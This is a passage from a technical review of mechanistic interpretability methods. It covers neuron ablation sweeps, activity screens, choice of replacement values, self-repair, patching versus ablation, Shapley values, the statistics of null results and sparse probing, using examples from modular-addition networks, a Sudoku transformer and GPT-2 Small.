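| Keep only the five key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing everything except the key frequencies slightly improved the network, while removing the ten directions made it worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did not hurt performance. Four more training runs with different random starting weights produced networks with three or four key frequencies each, which differed from run to run. Removing the key frequencies from these networks raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

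The mechanism therefore uses many neurons but only a few frequencies. It does not need superposition, since ten directions fit easily into a layer of 512 neurons.

### What a screen of this network would find

We can use an idealised version of the network to estimate the effect of removing one neuron. In this version, the 433 neurons divide evenly among the five frequencies, about 87 to each, every neuron supplies an equal share of its group's cosine wave, and all five waves have the same height. Removing one neuron then lowers its group's wave by 1/87, or about 1.1%, while removing the whole group eliminates the wave.

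If each wave has a height of 1, the correct answer scores 5. The next-highest score is 2.59, for the answer 16 places away, so the margin is 2.41. Frequency 52 accounts for 1.65 of this margin. Removing one of its 87 neurons therefore reduces the margin by only 0.02, while removing all of them reduces it to 0.76.

Each wave would need a height of about 6.8 logits to match the real network's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. At that height, removing one neuron from the group for frequency 52 raises the loss by about 10%, to 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. Removing the whole group raises it to about 0.012, nearly 50,000 times the original loss. The correct answer still has the highest logit in both cases, so every neuron would score zero in a screen that measured accuracy.

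Ranking neurons by their effect on loss would be misleading. Removing a neuron from any of the other four groups raises the loss by only about 2 to 4%, because those groups' frequencies do less to separate the correct answer from its closest competitor. The 87 highest-scoring neurons would all belong to frequency 52, so a researcher who kept only these would have that complete group and none of the other four. Frequency 52 cannot do the task well by itself, since it gives a cosine of 0.994 to the answer 13 places away from the correct one.

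The real groups are less even in size than this. The group for frequency 14 has 44 neurons, so each is 2.3% of the total, while the other four groups average 97 neurons, or 1.0% per neuron. A neuron's contribution also varies with the input, so removing it will hurt some sums more than others.

### Why one frequency needs several neurons

It might seem wasteful to use 87 neurons for one wave. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, use a simple model of a neuron that helps to explain it. For addition modulo n, a neuron with frequency f has the pre-activation

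cos(2πf(a − s_A)/n) + cos(2πf(b − s_B)/n)

and its output weight for the answer c is proportional to

cos(2πf(c − s_A − s_B)/n)

Each neuron's shifts s_A and s_B are fixed, so a single neuron always raises the logits of the same answers, and the input changes only how much it raises them. A single neuron therefore cannot produce a peak that moves with a + b. A group of neurons with different shifts can, because the neurons whose shifts best match the input are the most active, and the group's total peaks near the correct answer. The neurons in a group are therefore not interchangeable, even though they share a frequency.

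McCracken and colleagues studied transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. They argue that the different algorithms other researchers had reported for this task are all versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. With the exact theorem, one can identify a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers close together on its circle, and only the correct answer is in every set.

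Their analysis also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Under one choice of the constants in their theorem, the number must exceed ln(n). For n = 113 this is 4.7, and Nanda and colleagues' main network has five key frequencies. The match may be a coincidence, because the constants are adjustable and the other four networks had only three or four key frequencies. The rule also depends on the architecture. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn about n/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding an embedding or a second layer reduces the number so much.

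The theory does not predict how many neurons each frequency needs, so they measured average group sizes over 500 training runs for each of three architectures. For addition modulo 66, frequencies 22 and 33 had substantially fewer neurons than the others. A wave with frequency 33 distinguishes only odd numbers from even ones, and a wave with frequency 22 distinguishes numbers only by their remainder after division by 3, so these groups may need fewer different shifts. This can't be the whole explanation, because not every frequency that shares a factor with 66 had a smaller group.

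Their individual examples include a group of 14 neurons and groups of only four. In one MLP, they removed increasing numbers of randomly chosen neurons from each group. Two of the groups had four neurons each, and these neurons combined several related frequencies instead of having one. Removing all four neurons of such a group had little effect on accuracy. A whole group may therefore be unnecessary, and we cannot assume that every frequency in a network involves a large group of neurons.

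Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. Those trained on multiplication used all frequencies about equally, rather than only a few, and mostly as cosines. This may be because the ordinary frequencies are the wrong basis for multiplication. Modulo a prime, one can relabel the non-zero numbers so that multiplying them becomes adding their labels, as with logarithms. A single wave in the relabelled order spreads evenly over all the ordinary frequencies, so a network that learned multiplication this way could use very few waves and still appear to use every frequency in an ordinary Fourier analysis.

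### The same adder with indirect inputs

The networks described so far receive the numbers to be added directly. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied a two-layer transformer that sometimes has to look them up first. A typical input assigns values to several variables, such as c = 1 and b = 17, and the model must then compute b + 19 modulo 59. The model has one attention head per layer and a single MLP of 512 neurons after the second attention layer.

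The first attention layer links each number to the variable before it, and the second uses these links to fetch the right numbers. The information that reaches the MLP looks almost the same whether the problem contained variables or plain numbers. Exoo and colleagues then isolated the final part of the network. They gave the MLP only what the second attention layer would write for two numbers, and converted the MLP's output directly into logits. This reduced network got all but about two of the 3,481 possible sums right (99.94%).

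The same neurons therefore do the addition in both kinds of problem, which differ mainly in what the attention layers do. A researcher who screened neurons by comparing their activity on problems with and without variables would find little difference in the neurons that do the adding.

It is less certain that these neurons form groups by frequency, as the neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network do. Exoo and colleagues show a near-perfect match to the expected wave pattern for one neuron, with frequency 11, and they analyze only one training run in detail.

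### A neuron for each Sudoku cell

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles one move at a time. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and 3 × 3 box. The model has 3,456 neurons per layer and solved 97.5% of the test puzzles.

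The simplest move in Sudoku is to fill a naked single, a cell for which the rules leave only one possible digit. Kniazev and Fijalkow looked for neurons in the last layer that detect naked singles. For each cell and neuron, they took the neuron's average activation when the cell had one possible digit and subtracted its highest average for any other number of possible digits. Most of the differences were close to zero, but 91 neurons had a difference above 3. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one such neuron and 10 had two.

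These neurons influence which cell the model fills, not which digit it puts there. Just before the last MLP layer, the correct digit already ranked first among the nine options for its cell in 98.77% of cases. Each neuron's output raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount and has almost no effect on other cells. The correct digit therefore keeps its lead, and the model becomes more likely to fill that cell rather than another one.

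To test this, the researchers took 1,000 boards with two naked singles each. They set the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill to their average activation. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit for the other naked single rose by 0.66. The other cell comes from the same board and the same run of the model, so it is a good control for general damage, although it is not a matched random control.

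The activity screen worked here, and removing the neurons it found confirmed that they have a large effect on the behaviour. But the behaviour is narrow. The probability lost by one cell mostly goes to the other naked single, which is also a correct move, so the model needs the neuron to choose this cell now but may not need it to solve the puzzle. For the ten cells with two neurons, Kniazev and Fijalkow removed both at once, so we don't know whether either would have been enough alone. They also studied only one model.

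A screen that averaged over all cells could easily miss these neurons. If naked singles were equally common in every cell, a neuron that was essential for one cell would affect only 1/81, or 1.2%, of the naked singles. That is close to the 1.1% of a wave that one neuron supplies in the idealised addition network. The two averages would look alike, even though the Sudoku neuron is essential for one cell and the addition neuron makes a small contribution to many sums. To tell them apart, a researcher has to record the damage separately for different inputs.

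### Why the two networks might differ

The position of the neurons probably does not explain the difference, because both networks have them in the last MLP layer, where they act directly on the logits. A lack of space does not explain it either, because the addition network has 512 neurons for only ten directions and still spreads each frequency over dozens of neurons.

A more likely reason, though still a conjecture, is what the last MLP layer has to compute. In the Sudoku model, earlier layers have already worked out which digits are possible. Suppose they supply nine numbers for an empty cell, each equal to 1 if the rules exclude that digit and 0 if they do not. A neuron that adds these up, subtracts 7 and applies the ReLU will output 1 when eight digits are excluded and 0 when fewer are. One neuron can therefore detect a naked single. (It would also need some way to stay silent once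 the cell is full.)

The addition network has only one layer, so its neurons must do more of the computation. They must help produce a smooth wave whose peak moves with a + b, which a single neuron cannot do in McCracken and colleagues' model. If this explanation is right, we should expect bottleneck neurons where a late layer computes a yes-or-no output from information that earlier layers have processed, and dense populations where a layer has to approximate a smooth function of several inputs.

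The networks also differ in ways unrelated to the task. Nanda and colleagues used ten times as much weight decay (a penalty on large weights) as Kniazev and Fijalkow, and the learning rule can also change which solution a network finds. Training networks on both tasks with the same architecture and settings would help separate these influences from the effect of the task.

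## Removing one neuron at a time

Kniazev and Fijalkow selected neurons by their activity and then removed them. In an ablation sweep, the researcher instead removes every neuron in turn and records how much worse the model performs without it.

For each neuron, the researcher overwrites its activation with a replacement value at every token position, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and computes the damage score over all the test inputs. They restore the neuron before testing the next one.

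Changing the activation of neuron i in the last MLP layer from n_i to r changes the final residual stream by exactly (r − n_i) w_i, so the researcher can add this vector to the stored stream and recompute only the logits. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the researcher has to rerun all the later layers, and the score includes the resulting changes in those layers' outputs.

A null result is a score too small to tell apart from zero. It rules out the neuron as a bottleneck for the behaviour, at least on these inputs and with every other neuron in place. If every neuron gives a null result, the behaviour has no bottleneck neuron. A neuron may give a null result because it is irrelevant, because it is one of hundreds that each contribute a little, or because another neuron can do the same job. Removing it may also help on some inputs and hurt on others, so that the average is close to zero.

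### Three toy cases

Suppose a mechanism outputs 1 when it is intact, and removing a neuron sets its activation to 0.

If the output is max(a, b) and both neurons are at 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, while removing both reduces it to 0. Removing one neuron at a time can also mislead when the two are unequal. With a = 1 and b = 0.8, removing a lowers the output by 0.2 and removing b does not change it. These scores reflect only the difference between the neurons, although either alone can supply at least 80% of the output.

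Now suppose that 100 neurons each add 0.01, and the model answers correctly if the total is at least 0.5. Removing one neuron reduces the total to 0.99, which doesn't change the answer. The model still answers correctly after 50 removals and fails after 51. A sweep that measured accuracy would give all 100 neurons a score of zero, while one that measured the total would give each neuron 0.01, and these scores would add up to the original total.

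If the output is a · b and both neurons are at 1, removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0. Each neuron therefore scores 1, and the scores add up to 2, twice the original output.

| Output | Damage from each single removal | Sum of the single effects | Damage from removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 neurons adding 0.01 each | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| a · b | 1 | 2 | 1 |

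The gap between the last two columns measures how the neurons interact. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the interaction between two neurons as their joint effect minus their two single effects. This interaction is 1 for the maximum, 0 for any two of the 100 neurons and −1 for the product.

Without the joint removal, a researcher cannot reliably distinguish the maximum from the 100 neurons. If the metric is accuracy, both give scores of zero. If the metric is the output, the scores differ by 0.01 per neuron, which measurement noise can easily hide, and the difference shrinks as the population grows.

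Gong and colleagues prove a stronger result for backups that stay silent until something else fails. A researcher might know a unit's activation, the effect of removing it alone and how strongly the output responds to it, and still be unable to tell a silent backup from an irrelevant unit. For example, let the output be a + 2b + 2c, where a = 1, b = ReLU(1/2 − a) and c = ReLU(−1/2). Neurons b and c both have activation 0 and output weight 2, and removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. But if we remove a by setting it to 0, b rises to 1/2 and keeps the output at 1, while c stays at 0.

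### Neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), a single-author preprint from March 2026, reports a null result for the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Using 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, Balogh fitted the best linear approximation of the layer's output and measured how far the real output was from it at each token. He then compared the 25% of tokens where the approximation was closest with the 5% where it was furthest off. He counted a neuron as firing if its activation was above 0.1.

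Neuron 2123 fired on 0.4% of the nearly linear tokens and 80.7% of the most nonlinear ones. Seven other neurons showed the opposite pattern, firing on 75 to 99% of the nearly linear tokens and 16 to 26% of the most nonlinear ones. Neuron 2123 fired on 0.5% of tokens when all seven fired and on 94.7% when none did. Balogh compared this range of 94 percentage points with the ranges for 1,000 random selections of seven frequently firing neurons and one rarely firing neuron. The largest random range was 53.5 points. He calls the seven neurons a consensus and neuron 2123 an exception handler.

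Setting neuron 2123 to zero nevertheless changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, whether all, some or none of the seven were firing. Forcing it on when all seven were firing had no measurable effect either. Removing the whole layer raised perplexity by 16.9%, from 32.3 to 37.7. The increase was 10.1% where all seven neurons fired and 43.3% where none did. Balogh concludes that neuron 2123 indicates what the layer is doing but doesn't cause it, and that the computation is distributed across all 3,072 neurons.

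The conclusion about neuron 2123 is reasonable, at least for predicting this kind of text, but the one about the other 3,071 neurons doesn't follow. Balogh reports removing only neuron 2123 on its own, so there could still be a bottleneck elsewhere in the layer. Even if every neuron had passed the same test, their contributions could still be very uneven.

We can estimate how uneven the layer's effect could be across its neurons by converting perplexity back into loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a 16.9% increase in perplexity corresponds to a 0.156 increase in loss, and a 0.1% increase corresponds to 0.001. If the layer's effect were spread evenly, each neuron would account for about 0.00005 of the loss, or 0.005% of perplexity, which is about a twentieth of the 0.1% limit. If effects on the loss added up, 157 neurons just below the limit, or 5% of the layer's neurons,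 could account for the whole effect.

Balogh's breakdown by consensus makes the null result for neuron 2123 itself more convincing. Where none of the seven neurons fires, removing the layer increases the loss by 0.36, so neuron 2123 accounts for less than 0.3% of the layer's effect on the tokens where it is most active. But Balogh gives no confidence interval for the 0.1% figure, and he did not find the pattern in two larger GPT-2 models, where he tested only neurons with the same index numbers.

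### What the follow-up adds

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (April 2026) divided the neurons that accompany neuron 2123 into groups and removed each group. This time he gave 95% confidence intervals.

| Neurons removed | Change in perplexity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 "Core" neurons, including 2123 | +0.2% | +0.1 to +0.4% |
| 10 "Differentiators" | +1.3% | +0.9 to +1.7% |
| 5 "Specialists" | −0.3% | −0.6 to −0.1% |
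| All 20 | +2.1% | +1.6 to +2.5% |

These results are evidence that the layer's effect is not spread evenly across its neurons. The 20 neurons make up 0.65% of the layer, but removing them causes about 13% of the increase in loss that Balogh measured when he removed the whole layer. This percentage is approximate because the two experiments used different amounts of text. Most of the layer's effect must still come from the other neurons. There is no matched random control, so we don't know how much removing 20 arbitrary neurons would increase the loss.

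The effects of removing the three neurons separately add up to 1.2%, while removing them together has an effect of 2.1%. The neurons are in the last MLP layer, so no later layer can compensate for their removal. If the difference is more than noise, it must come from the final normalisation or from the way the loss depends on the logits. For example, the loss barely changes when the correct token's logit is far ahead of the others and its lead shrinks slightly, but it rises steeply once the lead is gone.

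The follow-up's activation measurements also differ from the original ones. In the first paper, neuron 2123 exceeds an activation of 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens and 1.0 on 6.2%. In the second, the figures are 70.9% and 11.3%, for the same neuron, model and source of text. The second paper also counts negative activations at the lower threshold, and GELU can go down to about −0.17, which might explain some of the discrepancy at 0.1 but cannot explain the one at 1.0. The neuron's selectivity is therefore less certain than it appears from the first paper's precise figures.

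### Averages that hide damage

The 0.2% increase for the Core neurons is an average of opposite effects. Balogh reports that removing them raised perplexity by 2.4% on tokens where few of the consensus neurons fired and lowered it by 0.4% on tokens where many did. The average is small because tokens where many fired are much more common.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), by Morcos and colleagues, tested whether channels in convolutional image classifiers matter more if they respond selectively to one class of image. Selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing a channel caused. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

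*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely lowers accuracy averaged over all classes, but found that it often lowers accuracy on a few classes by a lot. The unit's selectivity predicted that damage reasonably well. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), accuracy can also fall on some classes while rising on others. If removing a unit lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points on one of ten equally common classes and raised it by 5 points on each of the other nine, overall accuracy would not change.

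According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues agreed with Morcos and colleagues about single removals but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed units cumulatively. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that single-unit ablation can show whether a trained network uses selective units, but not whether the network needed to learn them. Researchers can investigate the second question by penalising selectivity during training.

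The choice of metric can reverse the sign of an effect. Balogh's second paper concludes that the last MLP layer is harmful on tokens where all seven consensus neurons fire, because it lowers the average probability of the correct next token by 0.020. But in the first paper, removing the layer on such tokens raised perplexity by 10.1%, so the layer helps by that metric. It also corrects 7,674 of the model's top predictions on those tokens, while making 3,530 correct ones wrong.

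Both papers can be right, because average probability depends mostly on confident predictions, while perplexity rises sharply when correct tokens get very low probabilities. Suppose the correct tokens in two places have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.02 with the layer, and 0.9 and 0.01 without it. Removing the layer raises the average probability from 0.41 to 0.455, but raises perplexity from 7.9 to 10.5.

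### Choosing the replacement value

Removing a neuron means replacing its activation with another number, because later parts of the model still take it as input, and the choice of number can affect the result. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can change the activation far more than is needed to remove the information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on half of the inputs and 11 on the other half. The information it carries is a difference of only 2, but setting it to zero changes it by about 10 on every input. Replacing it with its average, 10, removes the information and changes the activation by only 1.

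Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can do damage. The replacement deletes information that the model was using, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a zero may make the model treat the input as a different one, or put later layers in a state that never occurred during training. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the model relied on the component.

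Optimal ablation replaces a component with the constant that increases the loss least, and searches for that constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average. The best constant need not be the average. If a neuron is at 0 on 90% of inputs and at 10 on the rest, its average is 1, a value it never takes. When the loss is proportional to the size of the error, replacing the neuron with 1 gives an average error of 1.8, while replacing it with 0 gives an average error of 1.

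Optimal ablation replaces a neuron's activation with the constant that does the least damage, so it never does more damage than using zero or the average. It also never does more damage than resampling, which inserts the activation from a randomly chosen input, because the damage from resampling is an average over many constants, none of which does less damage than the optimal one.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small using indirect object identification. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing and 33.0% as much as using the average. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared these rankings with a reference ranking, which they made by using activations from the same sentence with other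 names. These activations preserve everything except the relevant information. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for the average and 0.590 for zeroing.

The components in this comparison were attention heads and entire MLP layers, so the figures may not apply to single neurons. If they do, a sweep that zeroes neurons could rank the wrong ones highest. Zeroing is less of a problem for a null result. The best constant never raises perplexity more than zero does, so if zeroing neuron 2123 raises it by less than 0.1%, the best constant does too.

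Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacement values on one scale. They ask the model to judge pairs of statements that are identical except that one is true and the other false. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation as it is, 0 moves it to the midpoint between its values on the two statements, and −1 swaps it for its value on the other statement. If the neuron is at 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, the midpoint is 5. Zero is on the same side of the midpoint as 4 but five times as far away, so zeroing the neuron is a dose of −5 on the true statement and +5 on the false one. The +5 dose exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it.

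Their results also show that a single neuron can have a large effect. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger model than GPT-2 Small, swapping the activation of one neuron in layer 18 reduced the model's preference for the right verdict by 52.7%. They had first noticed such neurons because the neurons' activity separated true statements from false ones most sharply. Here, activity was a good indication of which neurons mattered, which was not the case for neuron 2123.

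### When later layers compensate

When later components make up for the loss of an earlier one, researchers call it self-repair. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, three attention heads normally copy the correct name to the output. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

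To find backups, Gong and colleagues first remove a known set of components, then measure how much this increases the effect of removing each remaining component. Scoring every candidate takes about twice as many runs as an ordinary sweep, far fewer than testing all pairs. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time with their method and 60% of the time with single removals, where chance is 50%. When they started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method depends on knowing which components to remove first.

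Ahmad and colleagues argue that many compensating components are counterweights, which oppose another component all the time, rather than backups that switch on when something fails. Suppose an early neuron adds 10 to the margin and a later one always subtracts 40% of what the early neuron adds, leaving a margin of 6. Removing the early neuron also removes the subtraction, so the margin falls by 6 instead of 10. The later neuron appears to have repaired a loss of 4, although it has followed the same rule throughout.

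Removing a neuron completely tests only one dose, so it cannot distinguish the two explanations. Across several doses, a counterweight's response should change linearly, while a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units, including MLP neurons, downstream of the neurons carrying the verdict in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 68 units, the slope of the response was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to three doses also predicted the response at intermediate doses reasonably well. They had selected units whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common among other units.

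They also tested ten heads in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. Seven followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This conflicts with Gong and colleagues' description of a dormant backup branch in the same model and task. Gong and colleagues showed that removing the primary heads and holding the backup heads at their original outputs sharply reduces the margin, but both explanations predict this, since a counterweight held at its original output would keep subtracting from the margin.

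A silent backup can do the early neuron's job, but removing it from the intact model does no damage, so a sweep of single neurons misses it. Removing a counterweight from the intact model should improve the behaviour, so a sweep can detect it if the researcher also looks at negative damage scores. In both cases, the damage from removing the early neuron understates its contribution.

Self-repair cannot explain the null result for neuron 2123, because the neuron is in the last MLP layer and neurons in the same layer don't respond to one another's removal. An equally small effect would be much harder to interpret for a neuron in an early layer, because later layers could compensate for its removal.

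### Why patching and ablation disagree

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value on a second, chosen input. Researchers often treat a successful patch and a damaging ablation as evidence for the same claim, that the component carries the behaviour. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that the two interventions measure different quantities. Suppose a component with activation n contributes β · n to a decision. Patching it from input A into input B changes the decision score by

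β · (n on A − n on B)

while setting it to zero on input B changes the score by

−β · (n on B)

Patching therefore measures the difference between the two inputs, and ablation measures the level on one of them.

A version of Khemais's example has three components, each with β = 1, and a constant of 0.5. The model answers "A" if the total is positive and "B" if it is negative. Each component is 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, so the totals are 3.5 and −1. Patching any one component from A into B raises the total on B to 0.5 and flips the answer. Setting any one to zero on B instead raises the total only to −0.5, so the answer stays "B".

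Each component is enough to determine the answer when judged by patching, but none is necessary when judged by ablation. Khemais calls this redundancy, and no self-repair is involved. But the contributions add up, as they do for the 100 neurons, and the components look unnecessary only because the researcher recorded the decision instead of the total. A sweep that recorded the total would give each component a score of 0.5.

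Conversely, if a component has an activation of 5 on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, while zeroing it may destroy the behaviour. Patching is suited to finding neurons that distinguish two inputs, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects, but it will miss a neuron that matters equally for both.

### Shapley values

A neuron's damage score depends on which other neurons are present. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging a neuron's contribution over all possible sets of other neurons. For a group of N neurons, the value of neuron i is

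φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of neurons that does not include i, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and v(S) is the model's performance with only the neurons in S kept. This is the same as adding the neurons one at a time in random order and taking the average improvement when neuron i arrives.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies Shapley values to the units of trained networks and lists the method's attractive properties. For example, the values of all the units add up to the performance of the full group, and a unit that never contributes gets zero. *All for 1-Bit* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide how much capacity each layer of a compressed model should keep, notes that the Shapley value equals the isolated effect when there are no interactions.

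For max(a, b), the first neuron added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, while for a · b the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Averaged over both orders, each neuron's value is 1/2 in either function. Shapley values correct the missing damage in the maximum and the double counting in the product, but they don't show whether the neurons are redundant or depend on each other. Finding that out still requires removing each neuron alone and both together.

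Calculating Shapley values exactly is also impractical because it requires the model's performance for every possible subset of neurons, as *TokenShapley* (2025) explains for the general case. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets, and the 3,072 neurons of one GPT-2 Small layer have more than 10⁹²⁴. Sampling random orders gives an estimate, but each order through the layer takes 3,072 evaluations, as many as a complete single-neuron sweep. Most of these evaluations also run on a badly damaged network. On average, half of the other neurons are missing when neuron i is added, so its value may be weak evidence of what it does in normal operation.

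### Reporting a null result

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect of interesting size. Suppose a researcher measures the change in loss on n independent texts, and the changes have a standard deviation of s. The smallest average change that the experiment would detect 80% of the time, using the usual 5% significance test, is about

2.8 · s / √n

Balogh's second paper does report such a limit for a different experiment. He compared neuron 2123's activity in 15 pairs of sentences that differed in whether a verb could take an object, and found no difference. He notes that the test could detect a difference of at least 0.78 standard deviations. The formula gives 0.72, and correcting for the small sample raises it to 0.78. This is a large difference, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate one.

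A useful report on removing neuron 2123 would give a confidence interval for the change in perplexity and compare it with both the effect of the whole layer and an even share of that effect. The intervals for the groups suggest how precise such a test could be. The interval for the five Core neurons extends roughly 0.15 percentage points to either side of the estimate, while an even share for five neurons would be 0.025%, so a test with that precision could not distinguish an even share from zero.

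The researcher should also report the metric, the replacement value and the source of the test inputs. Balogh used only Wikipedia text, so his results may not apply to dialogue or computer code. The damage should be reported separately for different kinds of input, as with the Sudoku neurons. If removing a neuron raised perplexity by 10% on 1% of the tokens and had no effect elsewhere, the overall increase would be just under 0.1%, and the neuron would wrongly appear to have no effect.

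A full sweep needs a stricter test than a single removal. With a 5% significance level, about 1,840 of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons would appear to have an effect even if none did. Dividing the 5% by the number of neurons solves this problem but roughly doubles the smallest effect the sweep can detect. Restoring the original sensitivity would take about four times as many texts.

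## Picking neurons by what they respond to

Activity screens take much less compute than ablation sweeps, so many researchers have chosen neurons by what they respond to and removed only the best candidates, or none. This worked for the Sudoku neurons but not for neuron 2123, which was highly selective and had almost no effect when removed.

### Knowledge neurons and sparse probes

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They scored neurons with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much the probability of the correct answer changes as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual value. The score reflects a neuron's influence as well as its activity. Niu and colleagues (2024) later questioned whether changing these neurons acts on a stored fact or works through something more diffuse. In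 *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) adds that lists of neurons chosen this way use a cut-off that has no unit, describe a single stage of training, and are made without subtracting what a neuron ordinarily does at that position in a text.

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property, such as the language of a text, from a model's activations. Sparse probing limits the probe to a few neurons and measures how accurate it remains. If it remains accurate, the model may represent the property in those neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found middle-layer neurons that each seemed to respond to a single feature, but they cautioned that they could not prove this.

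A successful probe shows that the information is present, which is a weak result on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) found that probes can reach high accuracy even on control tasks with random labels. Wilam trained probes to distinguish words used in Python constructs from the same words in other roles, such as "for" in a loop from "for" in a comment. In a network with random weights, probes that read one layer of MLP neurons had a median accuracy of 80.2%. Since this network had learned nothing, the probes must have been using differences in the input that survive random processing.

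### Chance hits and inflated scores

Suppose a researcher compares each neuron's average activation on two classes of text and keeps every neuron with a p-value below 0.01. About 369 of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons would pass by chance even if none distinguished the classes. If 100 neurons did distinguish them, and the test found all 100, the list would have about 468 neurons, of which 79% would be false positives.

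Dividing the significance level by the number of neurons, as in an ablation sweep, removes nearly all of these chance hits. It does not remove neurons with tiny real differences, which become significant once the sample is large enough. With 10,000 texts per class, a neuron whose average activations differ between the classes by a tenth of a standard deviation would almost always pass, but a classifier using only that neuron would be right 52% of the time.

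The highest score in a screen also tends to exaggerate how selective the neuron is. Each score is the real difference plus a sampling error, and the error probably raised the score of the top-scoring neuron out of 36,864. With 200 texts per class, the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, in units of the neuron's own spread. If no neuron distinguished the classes, we should still expect a top score of about 0.42.

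If the neurons do differ, the expected real difference is

measured difference × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the real differences across neurons and σ is that of the sampling error. If both are 0.1, the top score will be about 0.59, but on average only half of it is real. (These figures assume normal distributions centred on zero, and errors that are independent from one neuron to the next.) The researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the neurons on one set of texts and measuring them again on another. The same applies to damage scores, since the neuron that does the most damage in a sweep has probably also benefited from luck.

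### Why an L1 penalty picks one of several similar neurons

With thousands of neurons, a researcher cannot try every small subset. The usual shortcut is to give the probe all the neurons and penalise it for using them. The probe adds up the activations, each multiplied by a weight β_i, and training minimises

Σ_t log(1 + exp(−y_t (b + Σ_i β_i n_i,t))) + λ Σ_i |β_i|

where n_i,t is the activation of neuron i on text t, y_t is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and b is a constant. The first sum measures the classification error. The second is the L1 penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer neurons with a non-zero weight. An L2 penalty uses β_i² instead of |β_i|.

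A weight of 0.01 adds 0.01λ to the loss under an L1 penalty but only 0.0001λ under an L2 penalty. An L1 probe therefore drops a neuron completely unless including it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds, while an L2 probe usually gives every neuron at least a little weight.

When two neurons carry the same information, L1 can give one all the weight and the other none. Suppose neurons A and B always rise and fall together, but B's activations are 1% smaller. To get a combined signal of 1, the probe can give A a weight of 1 or B a weight of 1.01. L1 puts all the weight on A because that makes the total smaller. L2 would give A a weight of 0.505 and B a weight of 0.500, because two medium weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. Rescaling the neurons does not solve the problem, since slight differences in noise can also determine which neuron gets the weight.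 On another sample of texts, that may be B, and the researcher would then report B as the neuron for the property.

An L1 probe may select a neuron that does not itself distinguish the classes. Suppose neuron A's activation is the signal plus some noise, and neuron B's is the same noise alone. B responds equally to both classes, but subtracting it from A removes the noise and leaves exactly the signal. An L1 probe scores neurons jointly, so it is not strictly a screen, which scores them one at a time.

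### A second look at hallucination neurons

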